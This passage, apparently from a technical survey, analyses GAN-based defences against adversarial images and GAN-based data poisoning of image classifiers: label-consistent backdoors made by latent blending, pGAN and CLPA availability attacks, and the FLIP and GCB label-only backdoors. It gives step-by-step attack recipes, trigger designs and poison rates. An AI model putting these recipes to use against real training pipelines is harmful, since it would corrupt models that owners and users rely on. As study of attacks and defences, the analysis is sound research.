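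FGSM is a perturbation method that shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. In the first results, it reduced one classifier's accuracy on MNIST from 99.7% to 21.7%, and Defense-GAN restored it to 98.8%. The attacker in this test supposedly knew everything about the defence, including the random starting points.

A longer search sometimes lowered accuracy. Against an attack made on a substitute classifier, accuracy rose to 93.3% at 400 steps but fell to 90.8% at 1,600, even though accuracy on clean digits kept rising. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the fall to noise that the longer search retains. Given enough steps, a flexible generator can reproduce part of a perturbation, as in the (0.1, 0.2) case from the two-pixel example. A defender therefore has to choose when to stop, which Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult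 without knowing the attack.

### What later attacks did to the claim

Samangouei and colleagues argued that Defense-GAN resists attackers who use gradients, because they would have to trace the effect of each pixel back through every step of the search. Gradients carried through so many steps tend to vanish or explode, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes as a common side effect of defences that run a network repeatedly. But adversarial examples may still exist when the gradient is unusable, and an attacker may be able to find them another way.

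Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed several ways to attack defences that obscure gradients. One runs the defence normally but computes the gradient as if the defence had left the image unchanged. This is roughly true of a defence that returns a close copy of its input, and the approximate gradient is often good enough. Another searches over latent vectors z instead of pixels. Every image G(z) is already in the generator's range, so a perfect inversion would return it unchanged, and the attacker can compute the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to z without differentiating through the inversion's search loop.

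"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradients that attackers could not use. Its attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. They reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 55%. According to a note in the results, the principle behind Defense-GAN has 0% accuracy, but imperfections in practice make the theoretically best attack fail. Part of Defense-GAN's remaining protection therefore seems to come from its inability to invert images perfectly, which is a poor foundation for a defence.

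A similar weakness appears when the attacker generates the whole image. The survey *Generative Models for Security* (2021) says that adversarial images from a generative model may defeat Defense-GAN because they contain no separate perturbation to remove.

InvGAN did somewhat better than Defense-GAN against the first of these attacks. In tests by Lin and colleagues, accuracy on MNIST was 87% with InvGAN and 79% with Defense-GAN, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it was 71% and 59%. (Their 79% and the earlier 55% come from different test set-ups.) They give no accuracy for CIFAR-10 and CelebA under this attack because it added heavy, visible noise to the images. They conclude that InvGAN is hard to attack with small perturbations. That may be true, but Athalye and colleagues warn that an attack may perform poorly because it is badly optimised, and we can't rule that out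 here without accuracy figures.

The cost on unaltered photographs is easier to establish. Lin and colleagues measured clean accuracy with and without each defence:

| Dataset | No defence | Defense-GAN | InvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 81% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 44% | 66% |
| CelebA | 97% | 89% | 93% |

Defense-GAN loses more than half of the accuracy on CIFAR-10 even without an attack. MNIST digits are simple enough for a GAN to reproduce nearly all of their relevant detail, whereas CIFAR-10 covers ten kinds of animal and vehicle against many different backgrounds. Defense-GAN does better on CelebA, probably because the faces have similar layouts and the test involves only one attribute.

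The residual can also be used to detect altered images, since an image that G reproduces badly may have been tampered with. Samangouei and colleagues proposed flagging images whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Lin and colleagues compared the original and the reconstruction in a classifier's features instead of in pixels. On a standard score for such detectors, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing, InvGAN scored 0.998 on MNIST and 0.81 on CIFAR-10 against FGSM. The perturbations on CIFAR-10 were only about a tenth as large, so the difference in scores is not due to the images alone.

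Thaker and colleagues try to explain the residual instead of discarding it. They look for a latent vector whose generated image, plus a perturbation, equals the suspect image, and they build the perturbation from a dictionary of attack patterns computed on training images. If the dictionary for the two-pixel example contains only (1, 0), a change to the first pixel, then x = (1.2, 1.9) splits exactly into the clean image (0.95, 1.9) and 0.25 times that pattern. Plain inversion gave (1, 2). The recovered image depends on which attacks the defender expected and included in the dictionary.

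### Why the poisoned image must be hard to learn

Turner and colleagues used GAN inversion to make poisoned images for their backdoor attack. Their filter, a classifier trained on a small trusted set, had easily caught mislabelled poison, while adding only a trigger to correctly labelled images had barely worked. The poisoned images therefore had to be harder to classify without looking mislabelled. Turner and colleagues accepted that a filter might still flag such images. They argue that ordinary datasets contain many poor photographs, and that an inspector who finds a blurry frog labelled "frog" will probably accept it.

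### Blending two latent vectors

Suppose that the target class is "frog" and the attacker blends in a horse.

1. Train a GAN on frogs and horses. Turner and colleagues used only the two classes in question, because this improved the reconstructions.
2. Invert one photograph of a frog and one of a horse, with 1,000 gradient steps each.
3. Mix the two latent vectors, with most of the weight on the frog, and run the result through G.
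4. Add the trigger, a black-and-white square of three by three pixels in the bottom right corner, and keep the label "frog".

For these steps, the attacker needs only images of the two classes and a working GAN, without access to the victim's classifier or a substitute for it.

With τ as the weight on the horse, the poisoned image before the trigger is

$$G\big((1-\tau)\,z_{\text{frog}} + \tau\, z_{\text{horse}}\big)$$

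The original paper prints this formula with the weights swapped, putting τ on the first image and 1 − τ on the second. Its figure and results use the convention above, in which τ = 0 reconstructs the frog and τ = 1 the horse. The mismatch remains in a later version of the paper, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019), which states that the first image belongs to the target class. Anyone who followed the printed formula with τ = 0.2 would get an image that is 80% horse and label it "frog", the kind of poison the method is meant to avoid. Below, τ always refers to the weight on the image from the other class.

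Blending the pixels directly is simpler but produces a double exposure, with a faint horse over the frog. Blending in latent space gives a smoother change, because nearby latent vectors tend to produce images that each look like a single object. In the later version, Turner and colleagues tested pixel blending as an alternative for attackers without a GAN. It generally worked less well than latent blending but better than the plain trigger. Some of the attack's success therefore comes from mixing in another class, even without a GAN, and using a GAN increases it.

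### Results by degree of blending

Turner and colleagues tested four values of τ with deer as the target class. At 0 and 0.1, the attack performed about as well as the plain trigger. At 0.2 and 0.3, it did substantially better once 6% of the target class was poisoned (300 images, or 0.6% of the training set). The images usually remained plausible up to τ = 0.2, so 0.2 was the only value tested that was both effective and reasonably safe from inspection.

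The images at τ = 0 serve as a useful control because they passed through the GAN without any blending. They differed noticeably from the originals, but the attack did not improve at this setting. This suggests that the loss of detail in inversion is not enough to make the model rely on the trigger.

With τ = 0.2 on all ten classes, the attack usually worked better than the plain trigger, most clearly when it poisoned 1.5% or 6% of the target class. Clean accuracy hardly changed, except when the attack poisoned every image in the target class. Accuracy then fell by up to ten percentage points, because the model recognised that class only by the trigger and misclassified the class's ordinary test images.

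The evidence that the images look plausible is weaker, because Turner and colleagues judged them themselves instead of asking independent inspectors. Among the 20 GAN-based poisoned images that their filter ranked most suspicious, they found none that was clearly mislabelled, though they describe many as heavily distorted. Such images might pass a check for wrong labels but fail a check for strange images.

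*HaS-Nets* (2020), which proposes a defence, independently tested the GAN-based attack with 25% of the target class poisoned. At an attack strength of 1.0, the attack success rate without the defence was 61% on Fashion-MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10. At 0.4 the attack failed on both datasets, although this may include the effect of the defence. The strength setting may not be on the same scale as τ. If it is, 1.0 would mean complete replacement by the other class, and the poison would no longer be clean-label.

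### Adversarial perturbations did better

Turner and colleagues also tried a method without a GAN. They took a correctly labelled image and changed its pixels, within a fixed limit, to maximize the loss of a separately trained classifier. Then they added the trigger and kept the label. In effect, they used adversarial examples during training instead of at test time, to make the image hard to learn. *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (2022) presents the attack in this form.

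For the main experiments, they limited the total change to 300, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes on a scale from 0 to 255. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 5 per value. With 75 such images, 1.5% of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. The GAN-based attack improved on the plain trigger by a smaller margin for most classes.

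This is surprising at first, since both methods make the image harder to classify. Turner and colleagues explain that during training the trigger only has to supply the little extra evidence needed to classify the poisoned images, but at test time it has to outweigh all the evidence in a sharp photograph of something else.

Suppose, for illustration, that a blurry blend of frog and horse contains 0.5 units of evidence for "horse". A trigger worth 1 unit for "frog" is then enough for the model to fit the label "frog" in training. At test time, the attacker puts the trigger on a clear photograph of a horse, which contains 3 units of evidence for "horse", so the model still predicts "horse". An adversarial perturbation can put 3 units of evidence for the wrong class into the training image. The model then has to give the trigger more than 3 units to fit the label, so it also predicts "frog"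 when the trigger is on the clear photograph.

### Testing the explanation with noise

If this explanation is right, an image that is merely hard to recognise should make poor poison. Turner and colleagues checked this by adding random noise with a standard deviation between 1 and 256 to images of dogs before applying the trigger. A little noise made the attack more effective, but a lot made it much less effective, even though those images were the hardest to recognise.

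This fits the explanation, because heavy noise removes the evidence for every class, so even a weak trigger is enough during training. But only images labelled "dog" contained heavy noise, so the experiment does not rule out that the model learned to associate noise with "dog" and relied little on the trigger. The blurry texture of GAN images could be a similar shortcut. In both cases the attack would fail at test time, when the trigger appears on a sharp image without noise.

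In the later version, Turner and colleagues tracked the model's loss on poisoned images during training, with and without the trigger. The loss was low with the trigger but stayed high throughout without it, so the model had not learned to recognise these images by anything else. They report this only for adversarial perturbations, but the same measurement on GAN blends could separate the two explanations. A low loss without the trigger would mean that the model had learned the blur or the remaining frog, while a high loss would support their explanation that the model learns the trigger too weakly.

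The later version also tests a fainter trigger, which shifts the corner pixels by only 16 out of 255 instead of replacing them. The success rate of the GAN-based attack rose greatly when the attacker used this faint trigger in the training images and the full black-and-white square at test time. This indirectly suggests that the model learned something about the trigger from the blended images, and that the stronger trigger could outweigh other evidence in the image when the faint one could not.

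The position of the trigger matters too. Many training pipelines randomly flip and crop images, and in tests with adversarial perturbations this made a trigger in a single corner almost useless. Placing a copy in each of the four corners restored the attack, which then succeeded more often with the random flips and crops than without them. Turner and colleagues suspect that flipping and cropping make the images even harder to learn from their content, so the model would rely more on the trigger.

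## pGAN and CLPA: generating images that lower a classifier's accuracy

The backdoor of Turner and colleagues worked with only a few hundred poisoned images because the model had to learn just one small pattern. An availability attack has to lower accuracy on ordinary test images without a trigger, so the poison must change what the classifier learns about whole classes. Computing the most damaging poison directly is too slow for deep networks, and the resulting images tend to stand out. The attacks pGAN (2019) and CLPA (2022) use a GAN to get around both problems.

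### One optimisation inside another

The most damaging poison is the solution to a bi-level optimisation problem, in which one optimisation contains another. Let P be the poisoned examples and w the classifier's parameters. The attacker has to solve

$$\max_{P}\; L\big(D_{\text{clean}};\,w^*(P)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*(P)=\arg\min_{w}\, L\big(D_{\text{train}}\cup P;\,w\big)$$

The right part is ordinary training on the clean and poisoned data together, and the left part is the choice of P that maximizes the resulting classifier's loss on clean data.

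A toy model with one parameter, w, illustrates such a solution. Its training data are nine clean numbers that average zero, plus one poisoned number, p, and its loss is the squared distance from w. Training sets w to the mean of all ten numbers, p/10. With p = 10, w is 1 and the average loss on the clean numbers rises by 1. With p = 100, w is 10 and the loss rises by 100. The attacker always gains by moving p further from zero, so the most damaging values of p are so extreme that anyone would notice them.

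*Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019), which introduced pGAN, points out that optimal poison for real classifiers is also often an outlier that a simple filter can remove. An attacker can add a constraint that keeps the poison close to the real data, but this makes an already heavy computation heavier.

The toy model has a formula for w, but a deep network must be retrained for each candidate P. Gradient methods avoid some of this retraining, but they require calculating how the trained parameters would shift if a pixel of the poison changed, which involves second derivatives of the loss. One such method, back-gradient optimisation, works backwards through the training steps. According to *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2022), it is less effective against deep networks.

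*MetaPoison* (2020), however, found an approximate solution to the bi-level problem for deep networks using only first derivatives, and its poison worked on networks trained from scratch. But it was mainly a targeted attack, which has a much narrower goal than lowering a classifier's accuracy.

### An autoencoder as the first generator

*Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) starts with a direct method that changes one pixel of the poisoned image slightly, measures how this affects the classifier's loss on a group of clean images, and repeats this for every other pixel. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a single step takes hundreds or thousands of measurements.

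They then replaced the pixel-by-pixel search with an autoencoder that outputs the poisoned image. They update the classifier once on that image and use the change in its loss on clean images to guide the autoencoder's next update. The table gives the average time to make one poisoned image.

| Clean images used to measure the damage | MNIST, direct | MNIST, autoencoder | CIFAR-10, direct | CIFAR-10, autoencoder |
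|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 s | 3.8 s | 260 s | 12.6 s |
| 100 | 36 s | 3.4 s | 581 s | 11.7 s |
| 1,000 | 346 s | 3.9 s | 3,448 s | 14.4 s |

The 239-fold speed-up that Ramirez and colleagues cite comes from the most favourable of these six comparisons (bottom right). The autoencoder saves almost no time in the top-left comparison.

With 1,000 clean images, the autoencoder's poison cut accuracy on MNIST from 96.8% to 16.6%, while the direct method cut it to 8.8%. On CIFAR-10, both methods cut accuracy from 71.2% to about 21%. These drops are large for an attack that injects one image at a time, but Yang and colleagues' setup favors the attacker. In their formulas, the network updates on the poisoned image alone, with no clean images in the same step to offset its effect, and the attacker knows the network's exact weights. They acknowledge that regular retraining of a larger network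 could weaken the attack.

When the direct method made a poison image from random noise labelled "6", the noise turned into a fuzzy shape close to a 6. Yang and colleagues had expected something very unlike a 6. They suggest that the most harmful image may have the overall structure of its labelled class but different features.

They call the classifier the discriminator, but it only measures the damage the poison does, and no network checks whether the poison looks real. They also found a way to detect the attack with little computation. The classifier's loss was much higher on poisoned images than on normal ones, so an owner could watch for unusually high losses during training and check accuracy when too many appear.

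### pGAN's three networks

pGAN adds a real discriminator. The generator G and the discriminator D work as in a conditional GAN, and a classifier C takes the place of the victim. Their joint objective is

$$\min_G\max_{D,C}\;\alpha\,V(D,G)+(1-\alpha)\,W(C,G)$$

V is the conditional GAN objective, restricted to the class whose label the attacker gives to the poison. If the poison carries the label "5", D compares it only with real 5s. The new term is

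$$W(C,G)=-\Big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[L_C(G(z))]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x}[L_C(x)]\Big)$$

L_C is the classifier's loss, which is high when C gives an example's label a low probability. λ is the share of poison in C's training data, and the clean images x come from all classes. As in ordinary training, C lowers its loss on the mixture, which raises W. G lowers W by making images on which C's loss is high. The second expectation does not depend on G, so G affects W only through the loss on its own images.

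The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances how hard the poison is to detect against how much damage it does. At α = 1 the classifier has no influence on training, and pGAN is an ordinary conditional GAN whose images resemble real 5s and do little damage. At α = 0 the discriminator has no influence, and nothing keeps the poison close to real data. Between these extremes G produces images that differ somewhat from real ones, so D can always do better than chance. The attacker therefore cannot use a fall in D's accuracy to 50% as a sign that training is complete.

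A small λ weakens the attack because G then learns mostly to imitate real images. G adjusts each image according to two slopes, one from D with weight α and one from C with weight (1 − α)λ. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the weights are 0.1 and 0.009, so D's slope counts about eleven times as much as C's. With λ = 0.45, C's weight is 0.405, about four times D's. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore recommend training G with a large λ even when the attacker plans to inject only a little poison. In their test on MNIST, with 20% of the victim's training set poisoned, generators trained with a small λ did less damage.

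The printed training procedure differs slightly from these formulas. Its generator step omits λ, so if the experiments followed it, λ could affect G only through what C had learned from the poison. The discriminator step also has a reversed sign, surely a misprint, which would train D to accept generated images.

### Two overlapping clouds

Muñoz-González and colleagues first illustrate the attack with points in a plane. They draw 500 "green" and 500 "blue" points from two slightly overlapping normal distributions and train pGAN against logistic regression, a classifier that separates the classes with a straight line. The poisoning points are labelled "green".

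At α = 1, the poison lies among the green points. At α = 0.2, it shifts towards the region where green and blue overlap but stays close enough to the green points that most of it would not count as an outlier. At α = 0, it lies far from that overlap. This happens because the loss in logistic regression keeps growing as a point moves further to the wrong side of the line, just as the damage in the toy model grows with p. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that a non-linear classifier would give a very different result.

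They then trained a fresh classifier on 40 genuine points and 8 poisoned ones, with no filter. The poison generated with α = 0 moved the boundary a lot, while the poison that had to look genuine had very little effect. They attributed the small effect to the simplicity of the problem, since a straight line between two well-separated clouds is hard to shift, and they meant the example only as an illustration.

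### Threes that pass for fives

The main experiments use two pairs of similar classes. The MNIST pair is the digits 3 and 5, with poison labelled "5". The Fashion-MNIST pair is sneakers and ankle boots, with poison labelled "ankle boot". The victim is a small neural network trained on 500 images per class. The poison replaces genuine images of its labelled class, so the two classes stay equal in size.

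With α = 0.1, the most aggressive setting in this test, poisoning 40% of the training set raised the error on clean MNIST digits from 2.5% to more than 12%. Larger values of α did less harm. The attack also did less harm on Fashion-MNIST, even though the error without poison was higher there (4.75%).

The 40% is a share of the whole training set, and all the poison is labelled "5". So 400 of the 500 images with that label came from the generator, leaving only 100 genuine 5s. Some of the extra error may come from losing the other 400 genuine 5s, which would hurt the classifier even if nothing replaced them.

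Many of the generated digits combine features of a 3 and a 5, and some look like a plain 3. The generated boots resemble high-top sneakers or low ankle boots. A person would have trouble picking them out, because some genuine Fashion-MNIST images are just as ambiguous, but would more easily notice a 3 labelled "5".

The same poison rate does less harm in a larger dataset. With 20% of the training set poisoned, the gap between the poisoned and the clean classifier narrowed as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images. Muñoz-González and colleagues expected this, because a classifier trained on more data is more stable.

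### How hard was the filter to pass?

All the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST errors above are for classifiers trained on data that had already passed through an outlier filter. The defender has 500 trusted images for each class. The filter measures the pixel-by-pixel distance between a new image and its nearest neighbours in a sample of these trusted images, and rejects the new image if the distance is too large. The threshold keeps about 95% of genuine images.

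On MNIST, with α at 0.1 or above, the filter rejected a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine digits. Real handwriting contains many unusual shapes, which the generator tends not to produce. Because the filter removed so little poison, the error would probably have been similar without filtering, though Muñoz-González and colleagues don't report that figure for these datasets.

The filter rejected few poisoned digits even at α = 0, where nothing constrained them to be close to real 5s. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that 3s and 5s share so many pixels that even a 3 labelled "5" is close to real 5s. If so, this filter is a weak test of the discriminator's value, since poison made without a discriminator would pass it too.

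The defender could also have made better use of the trusted images. There are as many of them as images in the victim's training set, so the defender could train on them alone. A less drastic option is the label filter of Turner and colleagues, which would probably catch the 3s labelled "5".

Muñoz-González and colleagues also compared pGAN with label flipping, which gives false labels to real images. pGAN did more damage and mainly made the classifier read 3s as 5s, while label flipping raised the errors in both directions. But the researchers used their own rule to flip only the labels least likely to stand out, and they expect unrestricted flipping to do more damage than pGAN when there is no filter. This filter let through even the α = 0 poison, so it might have let through unrestricted flips too, and comparing pGAN with those would have been more informative.

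### Is a high loss on the poison the right goal?

The bi-level problem maximises the loss on clean data. G in pGAN maximises the loss on its own images, which can be high even when the loss on clean data is low. Suppose that 20% of the training data are poisoned. One classifier might have a loss of 0.1 on the clean images and 2.0 on the poison, and another might have 0.5 and 0.4. The average over the mixture is 0.48 in both cases, so W is the same, even though the poison has done much more damage to the second classifier.

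In the toy model with ten numbers, whatever raises the loss on the poisoned number also raises the loss on the clean ones, because w has to move towards p to fit it. With p = 10, the loss on the poisoned number is 81 and the average loss on the clean ones rises by 1, so nine-tenths of the total increase is the poison's own loss. A deep network has more freedom, so it may memorise a few strange images without changing its predictions elsewhere, or it may fail to fit them. A high loss on the poison at the end of training can even be a sign that the attack has failed, because the network has not learned the false examples.

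pGAN partly avoids this problem by training C on the poison all the time. An image that C can easily memorise soon has a low loss, and G has to find something else. The images that remain useful to G are those that C cannot fit without giving up some accuracy on real images, such as a 3 labelled "5" that looks just like many real 3s. This is probably why the method works as well as it does on similar classes.

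Error-minimising noise shows that a high loss is not necessary either. It alters training images so that the classifier's loss on them is as low as possible. The network then learns the noise, which is an easy clue to the label, and learns little about the objects. At test time the noise is absent and accuracy collapses. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traces the damage from such attacks to these easy clues. An attacker who could use pGAN's W but not measure clean test error would never find this poison, because G would be moving toward higher loss.

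### CLPA and images that classifiers already get wrong

pGAN's attacker chooses the labels as well as the images. Zhao and Lao (2022), in *CLPA*, wanted clean-label poison. They start from the fact that every classifier misclassifies some perfectly ordinary images, and they call such images "natural poisoned data". A photograph of a long-eared cat that a classifier takes for a dog would be an example. Its label, "cat", is correct, but to the classifier its features say "dog".

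CLPA uses a GAN to generate many more images of this sort, in two phases. The first phase provides a GAN that makes realistic images, and the second fine-tunes it with a triplet loss so that its output resembles the natural poisoned data. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, CLPA starts with BigGAN, a large pre-trained generator that makes images of a requested class.

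A triplet loss compares three images by their features f, usually the activations in one layer of a network. In its standard form it is

$$L_{\text{triplet}}=\max\big(0,\;\|f(a)-f(p)\|^2-\|f(a)-f(n)\|^2+m\big)$$

Lowering the triplet loss moves the anchor a closer to the positive example p and further from the negative example n, until its squared distance to n exceeds its squared distance to p by at least the margin m. For CLPA's purpose, a natural choice would be a generated cat as the anchor, a misclassified real cat as the positive and a correctly classified cat as the negative.

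Suppose the margin is 1, and the generated cat is at a squared distance of 4 from the misclassified cat and 2 from the ordinary one. The loss is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. If fine-tuning changes the distances to 1.5 and 4, the expression falls to −1.5, so the loss is 0 and this triplet has no further effect on the generator. The formula doesn't keep the image recognisable as a cat, so the GAN's own training has to do that.

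Such images may not harm a classifier, because correctly labelled images that it gets wrong are normally the most useful for training, and adding more of them often helps. They can do harm if they crowd out typical images, or if they lack the details by which a person tells a cat from a dog. In that case the classifier learns to associate dog-like features with the label "cat". Yang and colleagues saw something similar when random noise turned into a fuzzy 6, as did Muñoz-González and colleagues with their in-between digits.

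Zhao and Lao report that CLPA lowers the accuracy of a variety of models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and that its images look plausible to people. The poison also evades a defence based on singular value decomposition. Such a defence finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and removes the images furthest along it, so it works best when the poisoned images form a separate group. CLPA's images imitate mistakes that occur naturally in the data, so it makes sense that they do not form a separate group.

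Whether CLPA is the first clean-label availability attack, as Zhao and Lao present it, depends on which attacks count as such. The attacks that Yu and colleagues analysed in 2021 also lower accuracy and leave the labels correct, but they make small changes to existing images, while CLPA generates new ones.

### What each attacker has to control

Muñoz-González and colleagues assume in their main tests that the attacker knows everything about the victim, including its training data and network type. They call this unrealistic in most cases but useful for finding the worst case. An attacker who knows less can make the poison using a similar classifier and hope that it also works on the victim.

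In the last pGAN experiment, the classifier inside pGAN was trained only on 3s and 5s, while the victim was a network trained on 10,000 images of all ten digits. With 4% of the training set poisoned, the share of 3s that the victim misclassified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly. That 4% is 400 images, a large number compared with the roughly 900 genuine 5s expected among 10,000 MNIST digits.

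CLPA's attacker does not need false labels, so the poison could survive a check by honest annotators. But the attacker does need a classifier to find images that are naturally misclassified. This classifier can differ from the victim's if the two make similar mistakes, and the range of models tested suggests that the poison transfers from one classifier to another.

Attacks that add faint noise to existing images need no false labels either, but the attacker has to alter nearly all of the data. This is because a network that also trains on clean images can learn the real features from them, despite the easy clue in the noisy images. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) criticises existing availability attacks for assuming that every training image is poisoned, and proposes one that works when only some are. Its criticism applies more to the noise attacks than to pGAN, which never poisoned more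 than 40% of the training set.

### Would the owner notice?

The main objection to availability attacks, and a good one, is that a test on trusted images exposes them. An attacker has to supply 40% of the training set to raise the error from 2.5% to 12%, yet the owner can detect the damage in minutes.

The objection assumes that the owner knows what accuracy to expect. On MNIST, anyone would be suspicious of a 12% error. On a new task, with no clean model for comparison, the owner may conclude that the problem is simply hard. If the test images come from the same poisoned source as the training images, the measured accuracy may also be misleading.

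An attacker can also concentrate the damage on one class. In the ten-digit experiment, about a tenth of the test images were 3s, so twelve more errors per hundred 3s would add only about 1.2 percentage points to the overall error. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which studies audio data, proves that monitoring overall accuracy is not enough to detect targeted attacks on rare classes, and that the amount of damage missed can depend on the size of the class. An owner who checks each class separately would still see the error rate on 3s jump from 1.1% to 13.1%. But an attack concentrated on one class resembles a targeted attack more than an availability attack.

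An owner who notices the damage still has to find the images that caused it. *ECLIPSE* (2024) argues that faint perturbations make it hard to tell even whether a training set is poisoned. One proposed defense is adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately perturbed images so that it relies less on faint patterns. According to *ECLIPSE*, later attacks designed to overcome adversarial training have succeeded.

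Some poisoners do not mind if the damage is visible. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) reviews a clean-label attack that people have proposed as a way to protect data from unauthorised use in training. Someone who does not want a company to train on their photographs can perturb every one before posting it, and would be glad if the company noticed that they were useless. The need to poison all the data is then less of an obstacle, at least until the company mixes those photographs with clean ones from elsewhere.

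The amount of poison an availability attack needs also depends on the model. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* examines when poison can push a model to parameters the attacker has chosen. For regression models, a tiny share of poisoned data can be enough, while in other cases the share has to exceed a threshold. The paper suggests that this explains why published attacks, which use very different poison rates, seem to give conflicting evidence about how vulnerable models are.

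More recent work shows that strong availability attacks on neural networks are at least possible. In some forms of shared training, participants send gradients, the directions in which the model should change, and a malicious participant can send a false one. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2025) constructs training data that reproduce the effect of such false gradients. The poison was less effective overall than the false gradients, but it could still destroy a network's accuracy, even with a defence against gradient attacks in place. The gradient that an image produces depends on the network's current parameters, so an attacker would need to follow the training as it happens, which someone who posts images on the web and waits for a scraper cannot do.

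## GCB: a conditional InfoGAN that chooses which labels to falsify

pGAN and CLPA use a GAN to make poisoned images. Generative Clean-Image Backdoors (GCB), which Xu and colleagues published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, needs no new images at all. The attacker is a dishonest annotator who can view some or all of the training images and falsify a few labels, but cannot alter a pixel or influence how the victim trains the model. The attacker trains a conditional InfoGAN to find a visual feature that a small share of the images already have, such as an unusual colour, and gives those images the target label. The victim's model then learns to associate the feature with the target class. At test time, the attacker uses the same GAN to add the feature to other images.

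### What earlier label-only backdoors cost

A trigger that occurs naturally in the training images also occurs in the test images. Suppose an annotator relabels the yellowest 10% of the training images as "cat". About 10% of the test images are equally yellow, and a model that has learned the rule will classify them as cats. With ten equally common classes, nine in ten of these predictions are wrong, so clean accuracy falls by about nine percentage points. Relabelling fewer images reduces this loss, but it also gives the model fewer examples to learn the backdoor from.

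Xu and colleagues compare GCB with three earlier attacks that face this trade-off. CIB (2022) is for multi-label tasks, in which one photograph can have several labels, and relabels every image that fits a chosen source class. CIBA (2024) works on ordinary classifiers but has an attack success rate below 50% even on CIFAR-10. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduced FLIP, the strongest of the three.

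FLIP's attacker works in three steps, as Dey and Islam (2026) explain in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*:

1. Make a private copy of the dataset with an ordinary backdoor, using triggers and false labels. Train "expert" models on it and record how their parameters change during training.
2. Take the clean images and search for labels that would push a new model along the same path. These labels can be split between classes, so that a truck counts as partly "deer".
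3. For each image, compute how far the highest-scoring wrong class exceeds the right one. Relabel the images with the largest gaps and leave the rest alone.

Jha and colleagues report an attack success rate of 99.4% and a loss of 1.8 points in clean accuracy when 2% of CIFAR-10's labels are changed. Dey and Islam repeated the attack with 3% of the labels changed and a faint wave pattern as the trigger. It succeeded on 99.7% of triggered images from the source class, close to the published 99.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. When the trigger was a small patch in the corner, the success rate was only 32.4%, compared with the published 99.9%.

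An average loss of two or three points in accuracy can include a larger loss in one class. Dey and Islam examined the label set released with FLIP for making trucks pass as deer. Of its 1,500 false labels, 1,297 were on pictures of trucks, about 26% of that class. In the extended version of the GCB paper, FLIP lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average when it attacked one class, but by as much as 13.3 points in that class. When it attacked every class except the target, the average loss was about four points.

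Xu and colleagues report that GCB, averaged over six datasets, has an attack success rate of 92.1% at a poison rate of 0.5% and reduces clean accuracy by 0.6 points. An earlier attack needed a poison rate of 10% to reach 50.9%, and it reduced clean accuracy by 8.6 points. They call this breaking the trade-off, but in both cases the loss is close to the poison rate, as expected from the yellow-image example. GCB reduces accuracy less because it needs far fewer false labels, and each false label seems to reduce accuracy about as much as in the earlier attack.

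### One objective for three requirements

A good natural trigger must meet three requirements that Xu and colleagues call existence, separability and irrelevancy. Some training images must already have the feature, since the annotator cannot add it. The model must be able to distinguish images with the feature from images without it, or it will need many examples. And the feature should be unrelated to the classes. If whiskers are the trigger, for example, the model will misclassify cats.

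Their network, C-InfoGAN, differs from an ordinary InfoGAN in what the generator receives. Instead of a random latent vector, G takes a real image x, its true label y and a code c that is either 0 or 1. It returns an altered version of the image, with the trigger if c = 1 and without it if c = 0. G can therefore edit any photograph directly, and the attacker does not need GAN inversion. With the label written out wherever the networks use it, the objective is

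$$\min_{G,Q}\max_D\;\mathbb{E}[\log D(x,y)]+\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(G(x,y,c),y))]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log Q(c\mid G(x,y,c),y)]$$

The conference paper's formula omits y, although the text says that the networks receive it. The formula also gives the GAN part as a single loss to minimise. This is right for D, but training G to minimise the same loss would make G help D. The extended version uses the usual min-max form.

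**Existence** comes from the discriminator. During training, c equals 1 at the intended poison rate, for example 1% of the time. To match the real data, G has to make triggered images that look like a particular 1% of the real ones. If c were 1 half the time, G would learn a feature that half of all images have. The annotator could relabel only a few of those images, and the rest would train the model to ignore the feature.

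**Separability** comes from the recognition network, Q. As in an ordinary InfoGAN, G's loss falls when Q can recover the code from the altered image. The more easily Q can detect the difference, the more easily the victim's model should detect it too.

The label condition is meant to ensure **irrelevancy**. Without it, G could make the code visible by turning every image with c = 1 into a frog, and D would accept these images as long as the frogs looked real and were not too numerous. Given the label, D can reject a frog labelled "horse", so G has to find a difference that occurs among horses and also among frogs.

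### How far the guarantees go

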